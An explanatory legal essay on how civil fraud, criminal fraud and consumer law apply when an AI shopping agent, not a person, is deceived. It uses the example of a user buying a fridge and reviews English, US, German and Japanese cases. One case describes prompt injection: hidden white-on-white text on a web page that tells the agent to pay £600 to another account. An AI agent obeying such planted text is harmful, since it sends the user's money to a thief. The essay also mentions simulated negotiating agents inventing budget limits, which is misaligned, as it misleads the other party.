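# Fraud and Consumer Protection Law When the Deceived Party Is an AI Agent

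## How the law defines deception, and three ways an AI agent can be misled

Many branches of law prohibit deception. Someone who loses money through a false statement can often sue for the loss, cancel a contract or ask a bank for a refund, and the state can fine or prosecute whoever made the statement. Legislators and judges wrote nearly all of these rules with human victims in mind, because until recently a person read the advertisement, listened to the salesman and typed in the account number. People have begun to hand those tasks to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that searches, chooses, contracts or pays for someone. The person or firm it acts for is the user, and the company that supplies it is the provider. If a fraudster misleads an agent and the user loses money, it is unclear whether these rules apply.

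In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue that false advertising statutes, disclosure mandates and trademark law all assume that somewhere in the transaction "a person is deliberating". This seems true of much of consumer law, but it is less true of fraud in general, because some fraud rules don't depend on the victim at all. How much trouble an AI agent causes therefore depends on what a given rule requires.

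### The parts of a deception rule

The civil wrong that English lawyers call deceit and American lawyers call fraud has the fullest set of requirements. Its five main parts are a false statement, the deceiver's knowledge that it is false, the victim's belief in it, action taken because of that belief, and loss.

The statement has to be a representation, meaning a statement of fact, express or implied, made to another party. A shop that takes orders for a fridge implies that it intends to supply one, even if its website never says so. Vague sales talk usually falls outside the definition, and so does a bare command, because it is neither true nor false.

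The leading English case on the speaker's knowledge is *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tramway company's prospectus announced that it had the right to use steam power, but it needed the consent of the Board of Trade, which refused it for most of the line. The directors had honestly thought consent was a formality, so the House of Lords held that they had not committed deceit. A claimant must show that the speaker knew the statement was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. The speaker must also have meant the claimant to act on the statement.

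Lawyers call the link between a false statement and the deceived party's action reliance, or inducement. The deceived party need not fully believe the statement. In *Hayward v Zurich* (2016), an insurer suspected that an injured worker was exaggerating, settled the claim anyway, and later got proof. The UK Supreme Court let the insurer undo the settlement because the worker's false account had influenced its decision to pay. Even so, people at the insurer had known of the statement and weighed it.

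Loss is the simplest part, at least when the money has gone and nothing has come back.

Other rules drop one or more of these parts. The table compares some of the main ones.

| Rule | What must be false or misleading | Deceiver's state of mind | Whose belief counts | Action because of it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit (England), civil fraud (US) | A representation | Knowledge or recklessness, and intent that the victim act | The actual victim's | Required | Required |
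| Damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 (England and Wales) | A representation | Nothing for the victim to prove; the maker escapes by showing reasonable grounds for believing it | The actual victim's | Required: the victim enters a contract | Required |
| Fraud by false representation, Fraud Act 2006 (England, Wales and Northern Ireland) | A representation | Dishonesty, knowledge that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intent to gain or to cause loss | Nobody's | Not required | Not required |
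| Deceptive practices, Federal Trade Commission Act (US) | A representation, omission or practice | Not required | A hypothetical reasonable consumer's | The claim must be likely to affect a consumer's choice | Not required |
| Misleading practices, Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (UK) | False information or a deceptive presentation | Not required | A hypothetical average consumer's | The practice must be likely to change that consumer's decision | Not required |
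| Bank refunds for authorised push payment scams (UK) | A trick | Fraud or dishonesty by the scammer | The actual payer's | Required: the payer sends the money | Required |

Legislators have dropped the knowledge requirement more often than any other part of the definition of deception. Coyle applies this to providers in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, a post on UK payment law. A provider that advertises its AI agent as neutral, when commercial incentives shape what the agent picks, may have made a misrepresentation without being dishonest. Coyle expects most disputes over bad selections to involve negligent or innocent misrepresentation, and expects outright fraud to be rare and hard to prove.

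The column on belief matters most for AI agents. Deceit, misrepresentation and the bank refund rule depend on what happened to a real person. The two consumer statutes use a hypothetical person, the "reasonable consumer" in the United States and the "average consumer" in Europe and the UK, and a regulator can win without finding anyone who fell for the claim. Liability under the Fraud Act depends only on the defendant, so a liar whom nobody believes can still be guilty. What must be proved can also depend on who brings the case. Under Rule 10b-5, the main US securities fraud rule, a private investor has to prove reliance, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, suing over the same false statement, does not.

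Even a rule that doesn't depend on the victim's state of mind may be hard to apply to AI agents. It may require a representation, and a court may have to decide whether anyone can make one to a machine. A rule about a real person's state of mind may still apply when an AI agent is misled. Some claimants argue from systemic reliance, which is reliance through a system designed to assume that certain statements are true, with no person considering each case.

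### What AI agents do, and how far people use them

AI agents can now handle a purchase from search to payment. Meta introduced one called Muse in September 2026, and *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that it does all three for the shopper. OpenAI, Google and xAI also have agents that buy. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026), a fraud-prevention company's tally of agent orders from merchants on its network, distinguishes two methods. ChatGPT's built-in checkout and Google's agent use a commerce protocol, which connects the software directly to the shop's checkout. Muse, Grok and several others use the shop's ordinary web pages, where they add items to the basket, fill in forms and pay. In the week of 23 November 2026, 80% of agent orders on the network went through ordinary pages, up from 15% in early September. Most of these purchases therefore now depend on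 software reading whatever a shop, or someone posing as one, has put on a web page.

Shopping by AI agents is growing very fast from almost nothing. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders between 26 and 30 November 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. Yet agents accounted for under 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). The payment company Stripe recorded only $20 million in agent orders that weekend, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe had processed $40 billion in total payments over the same weekend a year earlier, so the agents' share was roughly 0.05%.

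Many of the larger figures in circulation don't measure purchases made by AI agents. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites rose 91% in a year, but that figure counts people who click a link in an AI tool and then visit the shop themselves. These people still read what the shop says, and existing rules cover them with little difficulty. The legal problem begins when the person stops reading what the shop says, and most people have not yet gone that far. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task and that only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

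### Ana's fridge

This section compares the rules using three versions of one example. Ana, who lives in the UK, tells her AI agent to buy a fridge for at most £600, and she reads none of the web pages it visits. Such purchases are already possible. Muse launched in Britain in November 2026 with fourteen retail and travel partners, including Currys and Argos, according to Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026). Ana's order is fairly large, since about 10% of agent orders on Forter's network exceed $500.

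In the false-fact case, the agent finds a shop whose website lists a suitable fridge at £600 and states that it is in stock. The shop is fake and there is no fridge. The agent processes the statement as true and sends the £600. This meets nearly every requirement for deceit. The statement is false, the fraudster knows it and wants the money, the statement causes the payment, and Ana loses £600. But Ana has no belief about whether the fridge is in stock, because she has never heard of the shop. If she had sent a human assistant with the same instructions, the fraudster would at least have fooled a person, and a court could then ask whether the assistant's mistake counts as Ana's.

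Calling the software an "agent" does not make it equivalent to that assistant. As Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law*, a legal agent is someone who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control, owes that person loyalty, and can face financial or criminal penalties for misbehaving. Software does not agree to anything and cannot pay damages. Lawyers can borrow from agency law by analogy, but the rules on deceived human agents do not automatically apply to Ana's case.

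In the hidden-instruction case, the agent visits a page containing text that people cannot see, such as white letters on a white background. The text instructs the agent to pay £600 to another account, and it does. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as the same kind of text, and may follow instructions in the page as if they came from the user. The danger grows with the agent's access to money, and CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have already detected personal AI agents operating in customers' accounts.

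Ana again loses £600 to someone who plainly meant to take it, but it is hard to identify a false statement, because "Pay this account" is a command. A lawyer might argue that the hidden text implies a false fact, perhaps that it comes from somebody entitled to give the agent instructions. Another might say that nobody lied to anyone and that this is tampering with a computer. Unlike the fake shop, the hidden text could not have fooled a careful human shopper, who would see an ordinary page. Any test that asks how a typical consumer would have reacted to the page is therefore hard to apply.

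In the steering case, the shop is real and every statement on its page is true, but the seller has chosen the wording, order and emphasis to sway the AI model towards a more expensive product. The agent buys a fridge for £590 when one at £450 fits Ana's request better, leaving her £140 worse off. Sellers have a growing reason to try this because agents are less susceptible to advertising aimed at people, as Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports.

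A deceit claim fails here because the seller made no false statement, and it would also fail if Ana had done the shopping herself. The law mostly lets shops arrange shelves and write slogans to sway people. Ana's better hope is a rule like the UK consumer statute, under which a deceptive presentation can be unlawful even if the information in it is correct. But that rule measures the presentation against the average consumer, and the seller built this one for a machine. Proof is also a problem, because Ana has a working fridge that cost less than her limit and may never suspect anything.

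The steering case also differs from a similar one in which the provider is at fault. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the provider has a deal with that seller. The user loses in much the same way, but the complaint is that the provider was disloyal. In Ana's case, the provider may have done nothing wrong beyond supplying a model that a cleverly designed page can sway. How much the law should care about each of the three tricks depends partly on how often real agents fall for them, which has to be measured.

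Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains how it treats an "electronic agent", a program that acts without an individual's review. Such a program can probably bind its user to a contract, even when the other party is also using a program and no person has seen the terms. The user may be able to escape the contract if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. If Ana were American, the law could therefore treat her agent's purchase as her own. But the Act's rules on forming contracts do not settle whether deceiving the agent also counts as deceiving her. If it did not, she would bear the burdens of using an AI agent without the protection she would have had as an ordinary shopper.

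Civil fraud, criminal fraud, contract, securities, consumer and payment law each have their own rule on deception, with different elements. The question for each is whether the rule still applies when only the software encountered the false statement, hidden command or slanted page, and if not, which element is not met.

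## Civil fraud: the view that misleading the software misleads its owner

Civil fraud is one of the harder rules for Ana to use because she has to show that a false statement influenced the payment, but there is a good argument that English law already covers her. *Clerk & Lindsell on Torts*, a textbook that English judges often cite, says a claimant must have acted in reliance on the false statement, and a footnote adds that a machine the claimant controls can perform the act. Two High Court decisions support the footnote, although the claimant lost both times.

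### From human agents to software

Suppose Ana had sent a human assistant to buy the fridge, and the shopkeeper lied to the assistant. Ana could sue for deceit even though she never heard the lie, because a lie told to someone's agent generally counts as a lie told to that person. The shopkeeper lied to get a payment, and the lie led the assistant to pay with Ana's money. Without this rule, a company could hardly ever sue for deceit, since it receives information only through its staff.

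Software is not a legal agent, so this rule does not apply to it directly. Ana needs another reason to treat what happens to her software as happening to her.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, supply one. They distinguish status (whether something is a legal person with rights of its own) from attribution (whose act or intention the law takes something to be). Courts attribute employees' knowledge and intentions to companies, which have no minds of their own. When a program makes a contract under the US rules on electronic agents, Gervais and Nay find the necessary intent in the user's decision to deploy it. They argue that someone who gives software broad discretion also takes the risk of how the software uses it. On this account, Ana's agent can have legal effects for Ana without being a legal person.

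Gervais and Nay argue that attributing intentions to software does not amount to making it a person, because attribution applies one legal doctrine at a time, whereas personhood brings many legal consequences at once. The people and companies behind the software also remain responsible, and the software gains no right to sue or own property. They compare software to animals, whose behaviour can look purposeful. The law has dealt with dangerous animals mainly by making owners liable, without needing a theory of what the animal intended.

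The argument is about what AI agents do, so applying it to lies told to them is an inference, though it seems a fair one. Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence between two AI agents, and the agents regularly made things up, including budget limits that appeared nowhere in their instructions. Agency law generally holds the principal responsible for misrepresentations an agent makes within its authority. If Ana is responsible when her AI agent lies to a seller, it would be odd if she had no complaint when a seller lies to her AI agent.

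But if attribution works one doctrine at a time, counting the agent's purchase as Ana's doesn't establish that its response to a false statement counts as her reliance. The company analogy is also imperfect, because when a fraudster tricks a company, an employee has usually believed the lie. So Ana needs authority from the law of deceit itself.

### Renault v Fleetpro: lying to a machine

The main English authority is *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007). Renault UK offered discounts on new cars to members of the British Airline Pilots Association and their immediate families, and a company called Fleetpro took the orders. Russell Thoms, Fleetpro's only director and employee, also ran a website that passed the discounts on to internet brokers, who resold the cars to the public. Of the 217 cars Fleetpro ordered in ten months, only three went to people entitled to the discount.

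Pinsent Masons' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* describes how each order reached Renault. Thoms emailed it to a sales executive with the code "BALPA" or the number 46172, either of which marked the buyer as eligible. The executive printed the email, and his assistant typed the order into Renault UK's computer, which recorded the discount and ordered the car from the French parent company. Judge Richard Seymour QC called the assistant "the last human brain" to encounter the claim that an order qualified. Everything after the typing was automatic, according to SCL's *Lying to the Computer* (2007).

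Renault sued Fleetpro and Thoms for just under £700,000, and the judge had to decide whether someone can commit deceit by lying to a machine. He saw no objection in principle, provided that the machine acts on the claimant's behalf and its owner has set it up to process certain information in a way that it would not "if the correct information were given". Renault's computer easily meets this test, because it applied the pilots' discount to an order that carried the code.

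The machine mattered because it was hard to show that Renault's employees had been deceived. The pilots' scheme had produced 217 orders in ten months, while a similar scheme for Microsoft had produced five sales in three years. The judge found that two employees had either understood what Fleetpro was doing or closed their eyes to it. Fleetpro argued that Renault's own decision to process the orders therefore broke the link between the lie and the loss. The judge rejected this, following a 1914 ruling that a deceiver cannot defend himself by showing that the victim's agent knew the truth. By analogy, a fake shop could not escape liability by showing that Ana's AI agent had logged a warning about the site before paying.

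Renault lost because it could not prove a loss. It had made some profit on every car, and most or all of the cars were built to order, so without the false orders it would not have built them or earned that profit. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor, explains that Renault had not shown that it would otherwise have sold to the same customers at the usual price. Fleetpro also kept its own profits, because a court would have ordered it to hand them over only if it had owed Renault special duties of loyalty.

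The ruling on machines is less secure than it looks. SCL notes that it is not strictly a precedent, presumably because Renault would have lost whatever the judge thought about lying to computers. The facts were also very simple, involving one code with one meaning and one effect.

### SKAT v Solo Capital: relying through a system

Mr Justice Andrew Baker examined the point much more fully in the Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), brought by the Danish tax authority, SKAT. Danish companies paid 27% of each dividend to SKAT as tax, and some foreign investors, such as US pension funds, could claim the tax back under treaties. Between mid-2012 and mid-2015 SKAT paid 4,170 refund claims worth just under 12.1 billion kroner (about £1.4 billion), all of them invalid. The claims arose from share trades timed around dividend dates, most of them under a scheme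 devised by the trader Sanjay Shah, and the traders settled them without any shares changing hands.

SKAT sued in London, and all its claims required proof that false statements had misled it into paying. One clerk, Sven Nielsen, had processed well over 90% of the refunds under this scheme, at times 70 to 80 a day. He checked that the figures were consistent and that the right papers were there, but the judge found that he gave no relevant thought to what the documents stated about shares, dividends or tax. SKAT therefore argued, as a fallback, that it had relied on the statements through its system. The judge then had to decide whether an unthinking clerk is equivalent to a computer, although *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Dechert, describes the process as largely automated.

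#### The test

Paragraphs 531 to 537 of the judgment set out the law on systemic reliance. The judge began with the example of an online application form that the software rejects unless the applicant ticks a box to state that something is true. If an applicant ticks the box falsely and the software accepts the form, the judge thought it perfectly orthodox to hold that the false statement induced the acceptance, even though no person ever reads the form.

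The judge reasoned that whoever set up the system made it accept forms with a tick because they thought an applicant who ticked the box would be making that statement. He called this "anticipatory reliance". The designer relies in advance on statements people will make later, and each routine acceptance of a form completes that reliance in a particular case.

The judge saw no reason to confine this to machines. If a clerk's only task is to confirm that a box is ticked, the clerk's understanding of the form is irrelevant, even if it is wildly mistaken. The designers' understanding does matter, so a claim could fail if the senior person who created the process believed the tick meant something quite different. If the checker interprets the documents and that interpretation affects the decision, the court looks at whether the false statement influenced the checker.

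A claimant doesn't always need direct evidence of the designers' thinking, because English judges apply a presumption of inducement. If a false statement was likely to lead the claimant to act in a certain way, and the claimant did so, the court infers that the statement helped cause the action. The inference is stronger when the lie was deliberate. In *Hayward v Zurich*, the case of the exaggerating worker, the Supreme Court described the inference in such cases as very difficult to rebut. Baker held that the presumption can also apply to an automated process. If nobody can complete the paperwork without making an important statement, the designers probably had that statement in mind. The claimant still has the burden of proof, and other evidence can rebut the inference.

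#### Why SKAT lost

SKAT failed at the earliest stage because nobody had made most of the statements it complained of. It alleged that each application represented, among other things, that the investor had owned the shares for Danish tax purposes when the company declared the dividend, and that the company had withheld tax from the payment the investor received. The form contained no such declarations, though SKAT had written it and could have asked for more information. The applicant simply claimed a refund of a certain amount, and the judge held that claiming a refund is not the same as stating the facts that would justify one.

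A possible exception was the covering letters from three of the four firms that submitted claims, which may have implied that the company had withheld tax. But Nielsen ignored covering letters, so they could not have induced anything. SKAT also had not alleged that the claims made the simplest statement available, that the investor was entitled to a refund, and the judge decided only the case that SKAT had brought.

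He explained at paragraphs 562 to 601 why SKAT would have lost on systemic reliance anyway. SKAT called no witness with first-hand knowledge of how it had designed the refund process, and the evidence that did emerge weighed against it. In 2006 a French company claimed more than half of all the tax due on one Danish company's dividend. Senior officials recognised then that the usual paperwork contained no information about the trading behind a claim, but SKAT later simplified its form. In 2012 an official wrote in an internal email that he dared not quantify the losses from unjustified refunds. By 2015 the disputed claims alone came to 75% of the tax on Carlsberg's dividend.

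The judge concluded that SKAT knew it wasn't receiving the information that would establish a right to a refund, and paid anyway. He also found that it would still have paid if the letters had openly described the money as compensation rather than a dividend. These findings were enough to rebut even the strong presumption that applies to fraud.

SKAT would not have lost merely because it was careless. The Commercial Court's *Press Summary* (2025) calls SKAT's controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", but also explains that a victim's failure to spot a fraud is no defence. A victim who believes a statement too readily is different from one who would have paid whatever anybody stated. Shah made much the same point on television in 2021, when he compared SKAT's behaviour to a street sign inviting people to help themselves.

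Courts elsewhere reached opposite results about some of the same activities. In February 2025, according to Expert Evidence, a New York jury awarded SKAT $500 million. In December 2024 a Danish court sentenced Shah to twelve years in prison over refunds of about nine billion kroner, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Shah fastholder uskyld i plyndring af Danmarks statskasse* (2026). The Danish court accepted that the documents sent to the tax authority were based on fiction. Shah denies wrongdoing, and his appeal opened in November 2026. The London judge treated the foreign decisions as irrelevant because he had to apply English law to the evidence before him. Still, the contrast suggests that the English result depended a lot on the particular statements SKAT chose to allege. Dechert reports that the Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027.

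### Applying the test to Ana's three cases

The false-fact case fits deceit best. The *Renault* test is whether the agent would have processed the purchase differently given correct information. An agent that learned there was no fridge would presumably not have paid for one. Ana lost £600 and received nothing, so she avoids the problem that defeated Renault's claim.

*SKAT* uses a slightly different comparison, which could make Ana's claim harder to prove. The judge asked what the claimant would have done if nobody had made the statement, not what it would have done if told the truth. Many shops don't mention stock levels, and agents may buy from them anyway. If Ana's agent would have paid without the words "in stock", those words did not induce the payment under that test.

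Ana does have a better statement to rely on, the shop's implied statement that it intends to supply the fridge. The judge discussed a similar example, in which diners order a meal they don't intend to pay for. Ordering implies an intention to pay unless the diners confess, so the court asks what the waiter would have done if they had. Ana's lawyer could likewise ask whether the agent would have paid a shop that announced it would send nothing. Logs, or a rerun of the purchase with that one change, could help answer this.

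A claim based on an implied statement may fail because some English judges have held that the victim must have been consciously aware of the statement at the time. In *Leeds City Council v Barclays* (2021), councils that had borrowed from a bank later alleged that it had implied it was not rigging interest rates. The claim failed because the possibility of rigging had never crossed their minds. Ana gave no thought to the fake shop's intentions either. *Clerk & Lindsell* doubts the rule, and Baker found it unnecessary to settle the dispute in *SKAT*. If courts keep the strict rule, Ana could still rely on the express statement about stock, or on systemic reliance, which does not require anyone to think about the individual transaction.

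To win a civil fraud claim in the United States, Ana would usually also have to prove that her reliance was justifiable. A defendant could argue that it was unreasonable to let software spend £600 based on a page no person had read. That argument will probably weaken as such purchases become ordinary.

A hidden instruction that is only a command still contains no representation. Adding "the user has already approved this payment" could change the result, because that is a false statement of fact. It seems unsatisfactory for a thief's liability to depend on whether he worded the text as a command or a statement.

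Two arguments could narrow the gap. In *SKAT* the judge assessed what a document conveyed by imagining a reasonable recipient with the known characteristics of the actual one. If the recipient is known to be software that reads invisible text and may mistake it for its user's instructions, a court might find that the text implies it comes from Ana. The judge also accepted that deceit can cover someone who intends to convey a falsehood that the words, read objectively, would not convey. SKAT had not argued its case that way, but the argument might apply to someone who hides text so that the software will treat it as the user's.

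Systemic reliance fits this case less well. An applicant who falsely ticks a box abuses a rule that the designers chose because of what the tick states. Nobody designs an AI agent to obey instructions hidden in white text on a white page, and providers try to prevent it. Dechert summarises the ruling as saying that exploiting SKAT's system is not the same as deceiving SKAT, and a defendant would certainly make the same argument. Ana might do better with a claim to recover money that left her account without her authority, because that claim would not depend on a lie.

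The main way the steering case could count as deceit is through a half-truth, a statement that is accurate but misleading because of what it leaves out. If the page described the £590 fridge as "reduced by £100" without saying that it had sold at £590 all year, Ana might have a claim.

### Did anyone design the AI model around a statement?

Even in the false-fact case, Ana may struggle to meet the design requirement. The tick-box example assumes a designer with a particular statement in mind. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, however, trained it on an enormous range of text and probably never decided that the words "in stock" should lead to a payment. Gervais and Nay repeat the common observation that developers grow these systems more than they build them, and that even they find the systems' decisions opaque. Dechert warns that businesses will struggle to prove deceit if they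 cannot explain how a system's design establishes reliance.

It is also unclear whose design counts. Renault and SKAT sued over their own systems. Ana did not design her agent and only told it to buy a fridge for at most £600. The provider that designed it has lost no money.

A court could treat that instruction as part of the system's design. The instruction makes sense only if sellers' statements about their products and prices are generally true, and Ana let the software spend her money on that assumption. She relied in advance on whatever a seller would state about them, and the purchase completed her reliance. On this view it doesn't matter that the model's developer never thought about fridges, because the relevant system is the model together with the task Ana gave it.

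SKAT tried a similar argument and lost. Its witnesses testified that it trusted taxpayers and banks to do the right thing, but the judge said such general ideas are no substitute for reliance on the particular statements alleged. A fake shop would argue that Ana merely trusted her software to shop sensibly. She has a decent answer if the shop lied about the price or the fridge's existence, since her instruction refers to both. That answer would be harder to extend to a false energy rating, because she never mentioned energy efficiency.

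Ana may be able to avoid the design question by using the presumption of inducement. The shop deliberately made statements that usually lead buyers to pay, and her agent paid. The shop would then have to point to evidence that the statements made no difference. The defendants in *SKAT* could point to years of internal correspondence, while the shop would need evidence of how the agent behaves. If the agent pays the first seller it finds, whatever the page contains, Ana is in much the same position as SKAT. An agent that accepts every claim it reads is less of a problem for her, because the claims affect what it does.

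There is also a case for not treating AI agents like tick boxes. An agent that compares several shops, rejects one because it has sold out and chooses another because of its price is acting more like a human buyer. The test in *Renault* fits such agents fairly well, since it turns on whether the machine would have responded differently to correct information and doesn't require a designer to have foreseen each statement. On that reading a general-purpose model is the easier case, because many more kinds of statement can change what it does. But Baker explained *Renault* in terms of design, and neither judge was considering a language model. The Court of Appeal may not settle the matter in 2027 either, since SKAT cannot win on inducement unless it first shows that someone made the statements.

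## Criminal fraud: the view that a machine cannot be deceived

The judges in *Renault* and *SKAT* were deciding who should bear a loss, so they could be somewhat flexible about what it means to rely on a statement. Criminal courts, which can send people to prison, have been much slower to accept that a machine can be deceived.

Their reluctance begins with the ordinary meaning of "deceive". In 1903 Mr Justice Buckley, hearing a case about a collapsed finance company, defined deceiving as inducing someone to believe that a false thing is true. English criminal lawyers relied on his definition for most of the following century. On that definition, a thief who uses a stolen card to withdraw money from a cash machine does not deceive the machine, because it cannot believe anything.

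AI agents make this view somewhat harder to defend, because they respond to a web page much as a human buyer would, but that may not be enough to show that they can be deceived. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes AI models as complicated mathematical functions that do not understand their tasks as people do. Some researchers would disagree, and models have improved considerably since. But a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the software believed something, and it is hard to see what the evidence would be. Ana herself may form a belief when her agent reports that a fridge is on its way, but by then the £600 has gone, and under the older English offences the deception had to come before the payment.

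Judges also have good reason not to stretch the word "deceive" to cover machines. People are entitled to know in advance what the criminal law forbids, so courts generally read offences narrowly and leave legislators to fill the gaps. German constitutional law goes further and bars judges from extending an offence by analogy against a defendant. A criminal court that treated a program's response as its owner's reliance might be making conduct a crime after the event, whereas a civil court that does so moves money between two parties.

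Defendants also argue that whoever sets up a machine decides what it responds to. If it releases money to anyone who enters a certain code, a person who enters the code has met the owner's condition, and it seems odd to call that a trick. This argument is weak when the defendant ran a fake shop, since Ana never agreed to pay for fridges that don't exist. It is much stronger when the software had no rules against what the defendant did, and it recently helped defendants in two American trading cases.

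### Vending machines, car parks and cash machines

Under the traditional view, people who cheated machines could still go to prison, because theft doesn't require deception. PastPaperHero's *Regina v. Hands*, a study note on an 1887 case, describes a man who put a worthless metal slug into a vending machine and took a cigarette. The court treated this as larceny, the old name for theft. The machine was only its owner's instrument, and the owner had agreed to part with cigarettes for real coins.

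Theft was a less useful charge when the defendant took nothing. In *Davies v Flackett* (1973), prosecutors charged a motorist with a deception offence for leaving an automatic car park without paying, but he escaped conviction. The case became the standard English authority that a machine cannot be deceived because it has no mind. It was a weaker authority than its reputation suggests, because the judges left open whether that was true of the Theft Acts, which contained the main deception offences. Even so, the High Court treated the point as the prevailing opinion in 2004, when a man named Holmes was resisting extradition to Germany over an alleged bank fraud.

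English judges could be generous to prosecutors when a person was involved in the transaction. In *R v Lambie* (1981), a woman kept using her credit card after the bank had asked for it back. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 12 Interactive key cases* explains that the House of Lords treated presenting the card as a false representation that she had authority to make a contract on the bank's behalf, and held that the jury could find this had induced the shop manager to accept the card. The manager's evidence suggested that she cared only whether the shop would get its money. Even a very thin belief was therefore enough if a person held it, but when shops replaced the manager's decision with a card terminal, prosecutors no longer had a human belief to rely on.

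The best-known case about a cash machine is *Kennison v Daire*, which the High Court of Australia decided in 1986. According to course notes on StudentVIP, the defendant had closed his account but kept the card, and he used it to withdraw $200. The machine was offline, and the bank had programmed it to pay anyone with a card and the matching PIN. He argued that the bank had therefore consented. The court upheld his larceny conviction because the bank would not have agreed to pay someone without an account, and a machine cannot consent on a bank's behalf.

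Under *Kennison*, the premise that software has no mind to deceive supports a charge of theft, because software without a mind cannot agree to a payment either. Nobody with authority therefore agreed to send £600 to the author of a hidden instruction. But theft fits coins and cigarettes better than bank transfers. A bank balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer. When Ana's agent pays, her claim on her bank shrinks and the thief gains a new claim on his. For this reason, the House of Lords held in *R v Preddy* (1996) that people who had received money transfers by fraud had not obtained property belonging to another. Parliament added a new offence within months, but it still required deception.

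### Taking belief out of the offence

Parliament solved the problem for England, Wales and Northern Ireland with the Fraud Act 2006, which replaced the deception offences. The offence in section 2 depends only on the defendant's false representation, dishonesty, knowledge and intent, so prosecutors don't have to prove anything about the victim.

Section 2(5) addresses the argument a defendant might still make that nobody can make a representation to a machine. A representation can count as made if someone submits it, or anything implying it, to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", whether or not a human is involved. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of a person entering a number into a chip-and-PIN terminal.

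An AI agent fits those words easily. The word "submitted" is slightly awkward, because a card user sends information to the terminal, whereas a shop posts a page and waits for Ana's agent to visit. This seems a minor difficulty, since the shop did submit its page to a web server, which is also a system for conveying communications. On this reading, the owner of the fake shop commits fraud by posting the page with the necessary intent, before any agent or person has read it.

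One drawback of this solution is that a person can be guilty of fraud even when the lie achieves nothing, so the criminal lawyer David Ormerod asked in a 2007 article whether the Act had criminalised lying. The requirement of dishonesty excludes some trivial cases, but juries have to decide which ones.

Steering is harder to classify under the Act than under the civil law of deceit. A representation is false if it is "untrue or misleading", so a seller could in principle commit fraud with accurate statements that together give a wrong impression. Section 2 does not refer to an average consumer, which helps Ana if only an AI model would have gained that impression. But the £590 page may do no more than put the seller's preferred fridge first and describe it warmly. A jury familiar with ordinary advertising would probably not call that dishonest.

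### Giving computers their own offence

German and Japanese legislators kept the traditional offence of fraud, which requires a deceived human victim, and created a separate one. Germany added section 263a to its Criminal Code in 1986, and Japan added Article 246-2 in 1987.

Under section 263a, a person commits computer fraud by influencing the result of data processing so that someone else suffers a financial loss, with the aim of making an unlawful gain. The offender can do this by setting up a program incorrectly, using incorrect or incomplete data, using data without authority, or otherwise influencing the processing without authority. The basic maximum sentence is five years, the same as for ordinary fraud.

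The words "without authority" could cover almost any breach of a website's terms. German courts have therefore tied them to ordinary fraud by asking whether the same act would have deceived a human clerk doing the computer's job. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, applied this test to a customer who uses his own card to withdraw more than the bank allows. The court imagined a clerk who checks only what the machine checks. That clerk would check the card and the PIN but not whether the customer could repay, so the customer would not have deceived him. Someone who uses a forged card does commit computer fraud, because the clerk would have taken him for the real cardholder.

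The false-fact case meets this test, because a clerk shopping for Ana would read that the fridge was in stock and pay for it, and the shop has used incorrect data. The steering case does not, because a clerk who reads only true statements has not been deceived. This holds even if the page exploits a quirk that only AI models have, since the imagined clerk is human and doesn't share it.

In the hidden-instruction case, the result depends on what the clerk can see. A clerk viewing the page on a screen sees nothing unusual and is not deceived, while one reading the underlying text finds an order to pay £600 in the middle of a shop's web page and, if sensible, ignores it. But the 2001 ruling suggests that the imagined clerk should have the machine's limitations. Suppose the clerk received Ana's request and the web page on identical unsigned slips of paper, which is roughly a language model's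 position. That clerk could easily mistake the thief's note for Ana's, and would then have been deceived about who was giving the order.

German prosecutors may also be able to use the last part of section 263a, which covers influencing the processing in some other way. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice applied it to people who used illicit knowledge of a slot machine's program to time their button presses, even though they had entered no false data. Hidden text that redirects a payment seems a clearer case of improper influence than pressing a button at the right moment.

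Article 246-2 fits hidden instructions more directly. It covers a person who gains by giving false information or an unauthorised command to a computer used for someone else's affairs, and so creates a false electronic record about property rights. The maximum sentence is ten years. A hidden instruction such as "Pay this account" is a command, so it need not state anything false. Prosecutors would still have to show that the resulting record was false, presumably because it shows a payment by Ana that she never ordered. A 2006 decision of Japan's Supreme Court helps them. The defendant had bought electronic money online with someone else's card details. The details were accurate, but the court held that he had given the computer false information because the cardholder had not made the purchase.

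### Wire fraud: a scheme and a material falsehood

Wire fraud, the main US federal offence for fraud committed by electronic communication, consists of a scheme to defraud and the use of interstate wires to carry it out. Because the scheme itself is the crime, the offence can be complete before anyone is deceived. In *Neder v United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors, unlike a private claimant in a fraud case, need not prove the victim's justifiable reliance or any loss.

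Prosecutors do have to prove that the falsehood was material, meaning that it had a natural tendency to influence, or was capable of influencing, the decision of whoever it was addressed to. No one has to have believed it. But a court has to consider what could have changed the recipient's decision, which is unnecessary under the UK's Fraud Act.

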